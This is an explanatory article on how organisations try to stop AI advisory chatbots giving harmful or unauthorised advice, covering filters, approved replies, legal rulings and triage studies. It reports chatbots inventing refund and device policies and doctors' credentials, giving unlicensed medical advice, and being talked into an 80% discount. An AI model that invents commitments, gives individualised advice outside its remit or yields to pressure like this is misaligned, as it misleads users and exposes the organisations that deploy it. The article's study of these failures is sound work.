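# Unsafe advice from AI advisory systems: high-risk filters, approved replies and human review

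## What AI advisory systems do and what makes their advice unsafe

An AI advisory system is a chatbot or assistant that answers questions with advice people may act on, usually on behalf of an organisation. Banks, airlines, clinics and government departments run these systems on websites and in apps to answer questions about refunds, pensions, symptoms or tax. Older chatbots match each question to a prewritten answer. Many newer ones use a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. An LLM can write a new answer to a question nobody foresaw, but nobody at the organisation has read that answer. Some of these answers would harm the person who follows them, and some go beyond what the organisation is entitled to say. Organisations try to prevent both problems with instructions to the model, automatic filters, replies that staff approve in advance,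 and human review.

### From question to reply

GOV.UK Chat is the British government's assistant for questions about public services. It is a good worked example because its builders have explained how it runs, in Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) and in an official record that DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, published in October 2025.

Suppose a user asks how to apply for a UTR, a tax reference number. Software first scans the message for anything that looks like a phone number, an email address or a payment card number, and rejects the question if it finds one. An LLM then sorts the question by intent. Greetings and requests for advice each get their own kind of response, while questions that government guidance can answer go on to a search. Another check blocks inappropriate questions before the system writes an answer.

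The search step, called retrieval, finds passages in the organisation's own documents that are relevant to the question. The GOV.UK index holds about 100,000 pages, which the software splits at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages. A separate model turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers even if they share few words. The system selects the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, giving extra weight to current, authoritative types of page.

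The LLM then receives the passages and the question together with the system instructions (or system prompt), the organisation's written rules for what the model should and should not do. The Government Digital Service tells the model to answer only from GOV.UK guidance and to cite the pages it uses. The model writes a draft answer. An LLM then checks the draft's tone and quality and looks for "any advice that might be given". Only a draft that passes this check reaches the user, with links to the source pages and a reminder to check the answer.

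Company assistants work in much the same way but have access to more personal data. *ShopEase* (2026), a design for a customer-support assistant, adds separate components to look up the customer's record, recall earlier conversations, and pass difficult cases to staff. The system instructions can be long and specific. A sample in *OffTopicEval* (2025), written for an assistant that helps patients prepare for appointments, permits medication reminders and safe-handling tips "but never prescribing".

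An instruction of that kind is only text given to the model with the question. It changes how likely different answers are, but nothing enforces it the way a bank's software enforces a withdrawal limit. Retrieval can also fail. Stanley and Lettie (2024) point out in *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* that the chance of finding every relevant passage falls as a document collection grows, and that the model may misstate the passages it receives or invent something that contradicts them. The user guidance *About GOV.UK Chat* uses the term "hallucination" for confidently giving false information in this way. Where the published guidance is limited, the Government Digital Service prefers a partial answer, or none, to a misleading one.

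### Harmful advice and unauthorised advice

Harmful advice is advice likely to injure the person who follows it, whether or not the system had permission to give it. Unauthorised advice is advice or a promise that the organisation did not approve, or that only a licensed professional may give, even if it is correct. An answer can be harmful, unauthorised, both or neither, as these invented cases from a clinic's assistant show.

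| | Unlikely to harm | Likely to harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorised** | The assistant tells a patient to bring a list of medicines to the appointment. | The assistant sends the clinic's approved reminder to drink plenty of water to a heart-failure patient whose doctor has restricted fluids. |
| **Unauthorised** | The assistant, whose instructions forbid diagnosis, tells a patient that a ring-shaped rash is ringworm, and it is. | The assistant tells a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, to skip the tablets for a week before seeing the dentist. |

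Reminders to drink fluids can be unsafe for some patients, which is easy to overlook. The sample instructions in *OffTopicEval* list hydration reminders among the lifestyle tips that are "general and safe". That is true for most patients, but whoever approves a reminder does not know who will read it.

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, describes a case similar to the ringworm one, in which an assistant built to answer questions about a clinical research platform is asked about treatment. Answering could breach regulations, professional norms or the institution's own policy "even if the information is technically correct". There is also the practical problem that a correct diagnosis today is weak evidence about the next patient who describes a rash in the same words, and no clinician takes responsibility for either answer.

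Promises also count as unauthorised. If an assistant offers a refund that the company's policy does not allow and the company pays it, the company bears the cost and the customer loses nothing. Stanley and Lettie put these unintended deals and commitments in a separate category from bad advice.

The distinction matters when choosing a safeguard, because a check for medical accuracy would pass the ringworm answer and a check for permission would pass the reminder to drink water. Both kinds of error matter most in high-risk advice, meaning advice in areas such as medicine, law, investment or self-harm, where a wrong answer can cause serious harm or break the law.

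### General information and individualised advice

Few organisations want an assistant that refuses to discuss medicine or money, so they usually let it give general information but not individualised advice, meaning a diagnosis, recommendation or plan fitted to one person's circumstances. Keeping the two apart is difficult. DSIT describes GOV.UK Chat as a source of "personalised answers" but also has each draft screened for advice, so the system has to fit its answer to the user without telling the user what to do.

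For medicine, the clearest definition of individualised medical advice comes from *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that interviews patients but leaves the advice to a doctor. The definition covers specific diagnoses based on interpreting a patient's symptoms, history or test results, and management recommendations that address the patient's own needs, including lifestyle changes, tests, referrals and drugs. Read literally, it would cover telling a person with crushing chest pain to go to hospital, which hardly anyone would want an assistant to hold back.

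A patient might ask, "I take warfarin and my back hurts. Can I take ibuprofen?" A reply that gives information might be, "Ibuprofen can raise the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin. Ask your pharmacist which painkiller is suitable." The reply "Take paracetamol instead of ibuprofen" is based on nearly the same facts, but it is individualised advice.

*PatientAgentBench* (2026), a framework for testing health assistants that talk to patients, uses almost exactly this change of wording to separate acceptable from unacceptable advice. Its criteria accept phrases such as "your provider may recommend", reject directives such as "you should stop Z", and require a caveat telling the patient to confirm with a provider. These criteria test how advice is framed, whereas Vedadi and colleagues look at what it is based on, so the two approaches can classify the same reply differently. For example,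 "Given your last blood test, your doctor may recommend paracetamol" has acceptable framing but uses one patient's results to suggest one drug.

Financial regulators have had to settle the same problem in law. For firms authorised by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the test is whether they make a personal recommendation. The FCA's *Helping firms provide more support to customers making investment decisions* defines this as a recommendation about an investment that is either presented as suitable for the person or based on a consideration of that person's circumstances. Recommendations issued exclusively to the public do not count. Firms without the right authorisation face a stricter test, because their advice on the merits of a particular investment can be regulated advice even when it is not personal.

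A saver with a pension in a high-risk fund might ask, "I retire in three years. Is my fund still right for me?" The firm can answer that investors approaching retirement generally want to protect their capital and so choose lower-risk funds, and that savers should keep their funds under review. In the FCA handbook's worked examples, a reply like this is generally not regulated advice. If the firm instead says that the fund is unsuitable so close to retirement and that the saver should move to another, it has made a personal recommendation to sell. In another pair of examples, a firm may describe the options for a pension pot neutrally, but if it adds that it selected them as relevant to people of the customer's age and risk profile, the customer may reasonably take them as implicit advice. An LLM that writes in a friendly, helpful style can easily add a phrase like "for someone your age".

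Disclaimers help only a little. Under the FCA's *Financial promotion and related activities* (2019), calling an investment a very good buy can still be advice even if the decision is left to the customer. The FCA accepts that a fair disclaimer may keep a firm from accidentally presenting an investment as suitable for someone. But given the wording of the definition, a disclaimer seems unlikely to change the status of a recommendation that is actually based on the customer's circumstances, and an assistant with access to the customer's record can draw on those circumstances.

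The legal definition of advice sometimes differs from the everyday one. In another handbook example, an online questionnaire collects a customer's circumstances and an algorithm suggests a portfolio. An unauthorised firm is giving regulated advice if the portfolio names specific investments. If it only gives percentages for different types of asset, the advice is generic and unregulated, even though the customer's answers still shaped it. UK rules also provide for an intermediate category called targeted support. The FCA's *Advice Guidance Boundary Review* describes it as suggestions for groups of customers with common characteristics, and the FCA handbook text dated April 2026 describes it as ready-made suggestions for clients who share a need or objective.

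Chatbots are harder to classify. The FCA handbook treats one-to-one conversation as riskier than an online selection tool, because customers are more likely to feel they have received advice and the firm has less control over the conversation. A chatbot converses, but like the online tool it lets the user stop, start again and try different figures. In July 2026 the Mills Review recommended that the FCA examine within three to six months how the boundary applies to conversations with general-purpose LLMs, according to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026) reported that in October the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said the boundary was becoming blurred and the regulator wanted to clarify the existing boundary, not simply expand its remit.

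### Where a safeguard can act

Stanley and Lettie divide a chatbot exchange into six phases, from processing the user's message to presenting the answer, and list safeguards for each. The main opportunities to prevent unsafe advice are before the model answers, when its draft is checked, when a reply is chosen, and when a person intervenes.

Before the model answers, the organisation can write system instructions, clean up its documents, and put a filter on incoming messages. A filter, or guardrail, is a separate check that inspects the user's message or the model's draft and then passes, changes or blocks it. Filtering the message is quick and can stop a dangerous exchange before it starts, but the message alone does not show what the model will write. An ordinary question about ibuprofen can produce either of the replies above. A filter on the draft can check the model's actual words, but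 the user sees nothing until the check is done. Vedadi and colleagues run every reply in the patient interview through such a check, which can remove individualised advice.

The organisation can also have the system send approved replies instead of text the model writes. An approved reply is a text, sometimes with blanks for data, that a responsible person must approve before the system may send it. Stanley and Lettie suggest using approved replies for specific high-stakes questions and the LLM for the rest. When no approved reply fits, the system sends a fixed no-match reply.

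Finally, a person can check a reply before or after it is sent, or take over the live conversation (a handover). In Vedadi and colleagues' system, a doctor reads the case, edits the proposed message and authorises it before the patient receives any diagnosis or plan. Unlike these measures, links to sources and on-screen warnings leave the reply unchanged and rely on the user to be careful.

Stanley and Lettie compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, which together block most hazards as long as the holes do not line up. The holes are more likely to line up when the layers are alike. For example, a draft filter that runs on the same LLM as the assistant may well miss the same hazards the assistant missed.

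### Misses and false alarms

A filter can miss a high-risk case by letting it through, or raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless one. In a hypothetical example, a filter inspects 1,000 messages, 50 of which are high-risk.

| | Filter flags | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High-risk messages** | 45 | 5 (misses) | 50 |
| **Harmless messages** | 57 (false alarms) | 893 | 950 |
| **Total** | 102 | 898 | 1,000 |

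The miss rate is 5 out of 50, or 10%, and the false-alarm rate is 57 out of 950, or 6%. Engineers often summarise the same table using recall, the share of high-risk cases that the filter catches (45 of 50, or 90%), and precision, the share of flagged cases that are high-risk (45 of 102, or 44%). DSIT says its team uses recall and precision, among other measures, to test how GOV.UK Chat classifies questions.

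Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this filter. It classifies 938 of 1,000 messages correctly, while a filter that never flagged anything would classify 950 correctly and miss every high-risk message. Precision also depends heavily on how rare high-risk messages are. If the same 50 came in among 10,000 messages, with the same error rates, the filter would raise 597 false alarms to catch 45 of them, and only 7% of its flags would be correct.

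Most filters produce a score, and the organisation chooses the score at which the filter acts. Setting this threshold lower catches more high-risk cases but also flags more harmless ones. When the filter misses a high-risk case, a dangerous answer may reach the user unless the model responds safely or a later check stops the draft. A false alarm may lead to over-refusal, where the system declines a question it could have answered safely, or may send a harmless case to a human reviewer.

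All these counts depend on someone first labelling each case as high-risk or harmless. If a filter meant to stop individualised medical advice lets through the reply "Given your last blood test, your doctor may recommend paracetamol", that is a miss under the definition of Vedadi and colleagues, but correct if the labeller goes by framing, as *PatientAgentBench* does.

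## Cases of unauthorised advice and who was held responsible

An AI system may give unauthorised advice by inventing a policy, misstating a real policy or law, giving in to a user who keeps pressing, or advising on something outside its remit. The kind of error affects who is liable, because a customer who believes advice that an official assistant volunteered has a stronger claim than one who pressed the assistant at length to give it.

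### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case is a small claim over two plane tickets. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The website's chatbot said that the airline offered reduced bereavement fares. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, quotes a screenshot in which the chatbot added that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, where the policy did not allow claims after travel was complete.

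Moffatt also phoned the airline that day and reported being told that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. There was no evidence that the agent said anything about claiming the reduction afterwards. Moffatt paid full fare for both flights, $794.98 and $845.38 in Canadian dollars, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. The following February, an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link to the correct page, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused the refund, and Moffatt took the claim to the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia.

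Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". The wording is his, although McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, like many accounts of the case, attributes the argument to the airline. Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

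The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements.

| What Moffatt had to prove | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care. | It did, because it was a service provider dealing with a consumer. |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. | The chatbot's reply contradicted the airline's own policy page. |
| Air Canada made the statement negligently. | It did not take reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate. |
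| Moffatt reasonably relied on it. | A customer had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. |
| The reliance caused a loss. | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute knowing that the full fare applied. |

The finding of negligence rested on very little evidence about the chatbot. Air Canada did not explain what kind of system it was, and Rivers did not discuss what testing would have been enough. The airline mainly argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why the policy page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one against the other.

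The Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and charges, which it put at $650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. (The itemised fares in the decision actually give a difference of $670.88. Two $10 slips in the addition both went against Moffatt.)

Air Canada did offer bereavement fares, but its chatbot misstated the conditions. This may not have been an AI error, because, as McMillan points out, the chatbot may have matched keywords to prewritten replies, one of which was inaccurate or out of date. In that case, a better language model would not have helped. The firm also suggests that a simple rule-based chatbot may be safer. However, Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot built from approved replies, went offline in 2023 after giving users weight-loss advice.

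### Cursor's device limit

In April 2025 a support bot for Cursor, an AI code editor made by Anysphere, told a user about a policy that didn't exist. Some users had found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When one of them wrote to customer support, the bot replied under the name "Sam" that a subscription covered only one device, as a security feature. The reply spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and several customers said they were cancelling their subscriptions.

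Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised and told users they could work on several machines. He said the logouts probably came from a change intended to make sessions more secure. The company refunded the user who had complained and began labelling the AI's support emails.

The case did not go to court, and a claim would have been difficult to win under the test in *Moffatt*. A customer could easily show that the statement was false, but someone who cancels a subscription because of a restriction that doesn't exist has lost little money, and the company suffered most of the harm.

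This kind of error can also get past a check that would have caught Air Canada's. Comparing the Air Canada reply with the policy page would have revealed a contradiction. If a company has no page about device limits, an invented limit contradicts nothing, so the check has to test whether any document supports the reply.

### The 80% discount and apparent authority

Customers can also pressure a chatbot into making unauthorised offers. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* (Hinojosa) describes a small UK business whose customer reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to create a discount and then keep raising it. When the discount reached 80%, the chatbot produced a coupon code. The ordering system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds and put the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. The only source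 is a Reddit post from February 2026 asking for legal advice, so nobody outside the business has confirmed the details.

The business had not given the chatbot actual authority to offer discounts. Hinojosa argues that the chatbot may still have had apparent authority, which depends on what the business led customers to believe. A company puts its brand on the chatbot and presents it as customer service, and customers cannot see which promises the company has approved. The company can test the chatbot and limit what it does, so holding the company to the chatbot's promises puts the cost on the party best able to prevent the mistake. Hinojosa argues that this would encourage companies to improve accuracy and keep human review, in answer to the objection that it would discourage them from trying new technology. Hinojosa adds that the law should not subsidise innovation that works only by shifting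 costs to customers.

This argument is good for a customer who asks about a discount and gets a plain answer, but much weaker for this customer. Apparent authority protects reasonable reliance, and an hour of haggling followed by a rejected code gives a buyer good reason to doubt that the shop has agreed. English courts also refuse to enforce a bargain when the buyer knew the seller was mistaken about its terms. Agency law traditionally requires the agent to be a person, and a chatbot is a tool, but that may not matter much in practice because a court can treat the chatbot's words as the company's own, as Rivers did.

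The ordering system's rejection of the code was also the only safeguard that worked. Nothing stopped the chatbot from making up codes, but it had no way to make the ordering system accept them.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot was giving wrong advice, including that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and that shops could refuse cash. All three practices are illegal in the city.

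The city had built the chatbot to answer these questions, so its error was misstating the law, not giving advice outside its remit. The error could also harm people who never used the chatbot, such as a waiter whose employer keeps the tips or a family that loses a flat. An owner who followed the advice would be the one breaking the law. American courts rarely stop a government from enforcing a rule because one of its officials described it wrongly, and a chatbot's mistake would probably be no better an excuse.

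Eric Adams, then mayor, defended the chatbot as a pilot that the city would improve, and the city kept it online with stronger warnings. The city faced political and financial consequences nearly two years later. In January 2026 Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, who was looking for budget savings, called the chatbot unusable and said the city would shut it down.

### The German ruling on invented credentials

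A German court has since considered the argument about autonomous chatbots in much more detail than Rivers did. The defendant, Aesthetify, is a cosmetic treatment company run by two doctors known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, who also star in their own reality show, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on the company's website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said they were and offered to book an appointment. In reply to further questions, it called them "specialists in aesthetic medicine" and "specialists in aesthetic treatments". Neither doctor has completed specialist training, and the last two titles do not exist in Germany.

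Aesthetify's chatbot invented doctors' credentials, and a consumer association sued the company. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* recounts that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered Aesthetify on 12 May 2026 to stop making the claims. Accurate source material had not prevented the false answer. Aesthetify said that its contractor had supplied the chatbot only with the company's own web pages and frequently asked questions, and nobody disputed that this material was accurate about the doctors' qualifications.

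Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, by calculating probabilities, so no human decision lay behind any particular reply. The court accepted that this might be true but held that it did not matter, because the company had decided to run the chatbot and could influence what it said. As evidence of that influence, the court cited the changes Aesthetify made after the complaint. The company had added an instruction to answer neutrally about specialist status and a keyword filter that suppressed the German word for a specialist doctor, and the false claims stopped. The court also drew on an earlier case in which the Federal Court of Justice had treated the output of a contract-writing program as the conduct of the company offering it.

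The court added that Aesthetify would have lost even under a test of reasonable care. People considering cosmetic treatment obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, so the company should have expected the question and made sure the answer was correct before launch. Aesthetify fixed the problem quickly, but the court still issued an injunction. German law presumes that a company may repeat a breach until it signs an undertaking with a penalty attached, and Aesthetify had refused to sign one. Each further breach could bring a fine of up to €250,000.

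The court did not decide whether a company is also responsible for false answers that a user provokes with leading questions. The 80% discount raises a similar problem.

The judgment was not final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). The Hamm court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the case raised new questions about who is responsible for a chatbot's false statements. In another German case, the Regional Court of Munich temporarily barred Google from spreading false claims about two publishers through the AI summaries above its search results, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*.

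DLA Piper suggests that the Canadian and German decisions may be part of a trend in which courts effectively hold companies liable for what their website chatbots say without requiring proof of fault (strict liability). The outcomes fit that description better than the legal tests the courts applied. Moffatt had to prove negligence, although the tribunal inferred it easily. The German court could order the company to stop without finding it at fault, but nobody in that case was claiming compensation for a treatment that went wrong.

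### Suits accusing OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence

Several lawsuits in 2026 concern ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, rather than a company's customer-service chatbot. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI, which makes and runs it, let ChatGPT give medical advice that only a licensed professional may give. The accounts below are the plaintiffs' allegations, not court findings.

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026), Winters alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a nearly fatal pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lungs. In The News International's account, *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical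 emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026), the claim centres on the resulting delay in emergency care. This is an allegation of under-triage, which means telling someone to seek care less urgently than their condition requires.

David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him dosing instructions and reassured him when he went against his doctor. He says he was in hospital with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026).

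The parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy filed the third suit in a California state court after her death. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for gradually reducing the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Laguerre (2026) covered the case on 29 October in *ChatGPT Medical Advice Death*.

CBS News reports that OpenAI responded to the Winters case by saying ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals. The company's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. By that standard, all three suits describe advice outside the system's remit. But a rule about how customers may use a product does not stop it from answering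 them, and Winters's argument is about what ChatGPT did in the conversation.

A schedule for reducing one patient's epilepsy drug is individualised advice under every definition in use. It is harder to say whether it is also the practice of medicine, because legislators wrote the licensing laws with human practitioners in mind. To find that it is, a court would have to decide either that OpenAI practises medicine when its software answers a question, or that the software's answers count as the company's acts. The reasoning in the Hamm case would support the second view, though it has no authority in California.

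To win damages, the plaintiffs also need to prove that the advice led to the injury. For Winters, that means showing that he would have gone to hospital sooner without ChatGPT. DLA Piper wrote in June, before any of these suits, that it knew of no US decision similar to the Canadian and German ones. All three suits were still at an early stage when the press reported them.

### Laws on chatbots and professional licences

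Some American states now have laws against presenting chatbots as licensed professionals. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, applies the state's existing rules on protected health-care titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. These companies may not use terms, letters or phrases in their advertising or AI systems that imply a licensed human is providing the advice. The state's licensing boards can enforce the law, and each prohibited term counts as a separate violation.

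AB 489 covers AI systems that falsely present themselves as licensed health professionals. A chatbot that introduces itself as "Dr Lee" would probably break the law, but one that says it is an AI and then works out a schedule for stopping an epilepsy drug probably would not. This is one reason the suits against OpenAI rely on the older idea of unlicensed practice.

Illinois regulates the service itself, but only for mental health. Since August 2025, nobody there may offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and the state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada has a similar law that also forbids AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide professional mental health care.

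Another California law, AB 316, rules out the defence that failed in Canada and Germany. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. According to DLA Piper, defendants can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame. These are likely to be the important arguments in the suits against OpenAI.

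### Whether disclaimers protect the deployer

Neither the Canadian nor the German case properly tested a written disclaimer. Air Canada said that terms in its tariff, the contract governing its flights, protected it from liability. But it never gave the tribunal a copy of those terms, so Rivers held that it had not proved the defence. An airline that supplied them might have done better. Linking to the correct information in the same reply as the mistake did not protect Air Canada either.

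Aesthetify argued that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes, so patients would check the answer. The Hamm court rejected this too, finding that many consumers place particular trust in computer-generated answers. It added that the company would hardly have put a chatbot on its website if it expected customers to distrust it. An explicit warning would be a stronger defence than an appeal to common knowledge, but much of the court's reasoning would still apply, because a company that invites customers to ask its chatbot questions cannot easily argue that they should have ignored the answers.

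Warnings did help OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in the US state of Georgia. When a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, it falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as having been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT's warnings that it could produce false information meant that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the statement as fact. However, the court had several other grounds for its decision. The journalist had also quickly established that the story was untrue and never published it, whereas a customer who books a flight because of what an airline's own chatbot told them has relied on the answer.

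MyCity shows how a warning can fail. Its page carried a notice that answers might be wrong, but when a journalist from The Markup asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it said yes. Users also can't tell from a general notice which answers are wrong.

Lawyers disagree about how much weight disclaimers should carry. McMillan advise companies to use them but warn that they may not give full protection. Hinojosa would not let businesses rely on standard disclaimers when the chatbot is presented as an official channel and speaks in the company's voice. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 already prevents a business from using a contract term or notice to exclude its liability to consumers for death or personal injury resulting from its negligence.

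## How often AI advice is dangerous: results of tests

Researchers estimate how often AI advice is dangerous by giving chatbots vignettes, which are short invented cases whose correct answers experts have agreed on in advance, and counting the errors. Lawsuits and news reports aren't enough to work out the rate, because nobody counts the conversations that went well. In the main medical tests of 2026, the share of emergencies that chatbots missed ranged from about 5% to just over half. Much of that difference comes from which cases the researchers chose and how they asked for an answer.

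### ChatGPT Health's missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team based mainly at Mount Sinai in New York began testing its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently someone needs care. Their study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), used 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results.

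The team ran each of these 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, producing 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care (because of poor insurance, for example), and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians had already set the correct answers. Half the vignettes had a single correct level, and the rest had two neighbouring levels that both counted as correct. The results below are for the vignettes with a single correct level.

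| Correct advice | Responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% |

When patients could safely have stayed at home, the wrong responses were over-cautious, and most suggested a scheduled appointment. In the emergencies, 33 of the 64 responses (52%) told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. This is under-triage, the error that Scott Winters alleges in his suit against OpenAI.

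The four emergency vignettes covered only two conditions: an asthma attack in a man who had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and the ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. Its explanations often mentioned the warning signs. In the asthma case, it described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing but discounted it, partly because he was "still speaking in full sentences".

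Adding laboratory results and vital signs raised ChatGPT Health's overall accuracy from 55% to 78%, mainly by making its advice less cautious for patients who could stay at home, but did not help in the emergencies. All five errors on ketoacidosis occurred when laboratory results were included, where some responses treated normal or mildly abnormal values as reassuring.

The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that it recognises classic emergencies but fails when the urgency depends on how an illness is likely to develop. The 52% under-triage rate covers only two other conditions, and most of the errors occurred in one of them. Including the textbook cases would have lowered the rate to 17%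 (33 of 192).

Comments from friends and relatives, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", had no significant effect when only one level was correct. In the borderline vignettes, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with a comment (32 of 240) and 3.3% of those without one (8 of 240), a fourfold difference. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), which compares odds rather than percentages and comes from a statistical model that also allows for differences between vignettes.

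A relative's opinion can clearly sway borderline advice, but in this test it rarely made the advice unsafe. Of the 32 shifts that followed a comment, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted. Some of the comments raised a false alarm instead of offering false reassurance, and only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. Press summaries can easily overstate this as a finding that relatives who play down symptoms cause missed emergencies.

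### Whether the answer format caused the errors

The prompt in this test resembled an exam question. It instructed ChatGPT Health to answer with one of four letters, use only the information in the message, and ask no clarifying questions. In March 2026, researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney argued that this format, not the model's ability, caused the failures. They have since added a second study and softened the claim, including in the title, where they added the word "only". The revised paper is called *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026).

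The original study used 17 new scenarios, which LLMs wrote under a physician's direction, and tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the exam-style prompt, the models chose the correct level 63.6% of the time. When the same cases were written as ordinary patient messages and the models could answer freely, accuracy rose to 70.1%. The difference was much larger in the asthma case. Two Claude models recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts under either format. When they had to pick a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended it in 4 of 25 attempts, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none, but all three recommended it every time in free text.

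This looks like strong evidence that requiring the models to answer with a letter caused the failures, but the study had weaknesses. For the ordinary messages, the researchers removed the system instructions as well as changing the answer format. They also used different scenarios from Ramaswamy and colleagues. All five models recognised the ketoacidosis every time, but this case was more obvious because the patient had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting and breathing fast.

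In the second study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six models on the 60 original vignettes. They compared the original wording with a rewrite in a patient's voice, and letter answers with free-text answers. A second physician checked that the rewrites kept the same facts and urgency, and had eight replaced. Two LLM judges then converted the free-text answers to the four-level scale.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
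|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's voice | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's voice | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

If the March argument were right, models would miss more emergencies when answering with letters than with free text. On the original cases, they missed more with free text, whichever wording was used. Fraile Navarro and colleagues accept that their earlier idea, that natural conversation restores the models' performance, does not hold in general.

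However, most people would not call many of the free-text "misses" dangerous. The judges gave all of them the 24–48-hour label, but the models had typically told the patient to be seen the same day. The scale has no level for "today", so the judges had to choose between an emergency and a wait of a day or two. For the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results, the models advised checking glucose and ketones immediately and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. About 60% of all free-text answers made the next step depend on something the patient would have to check or report. A chatbot user could reply with the reading, but the test ended after one answer.

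The critique does show that 52% should not be used as a general rate for AI triage. The same six models scored from 17% to 50% on the same four vignettes, depending on the format. The physician who audited a sample of answers also doubted that the asthma patient needed emergency care. This is one physician's opinion against that of the three who set the original answers, but it matters because the asthma case accounts for most of the errors.

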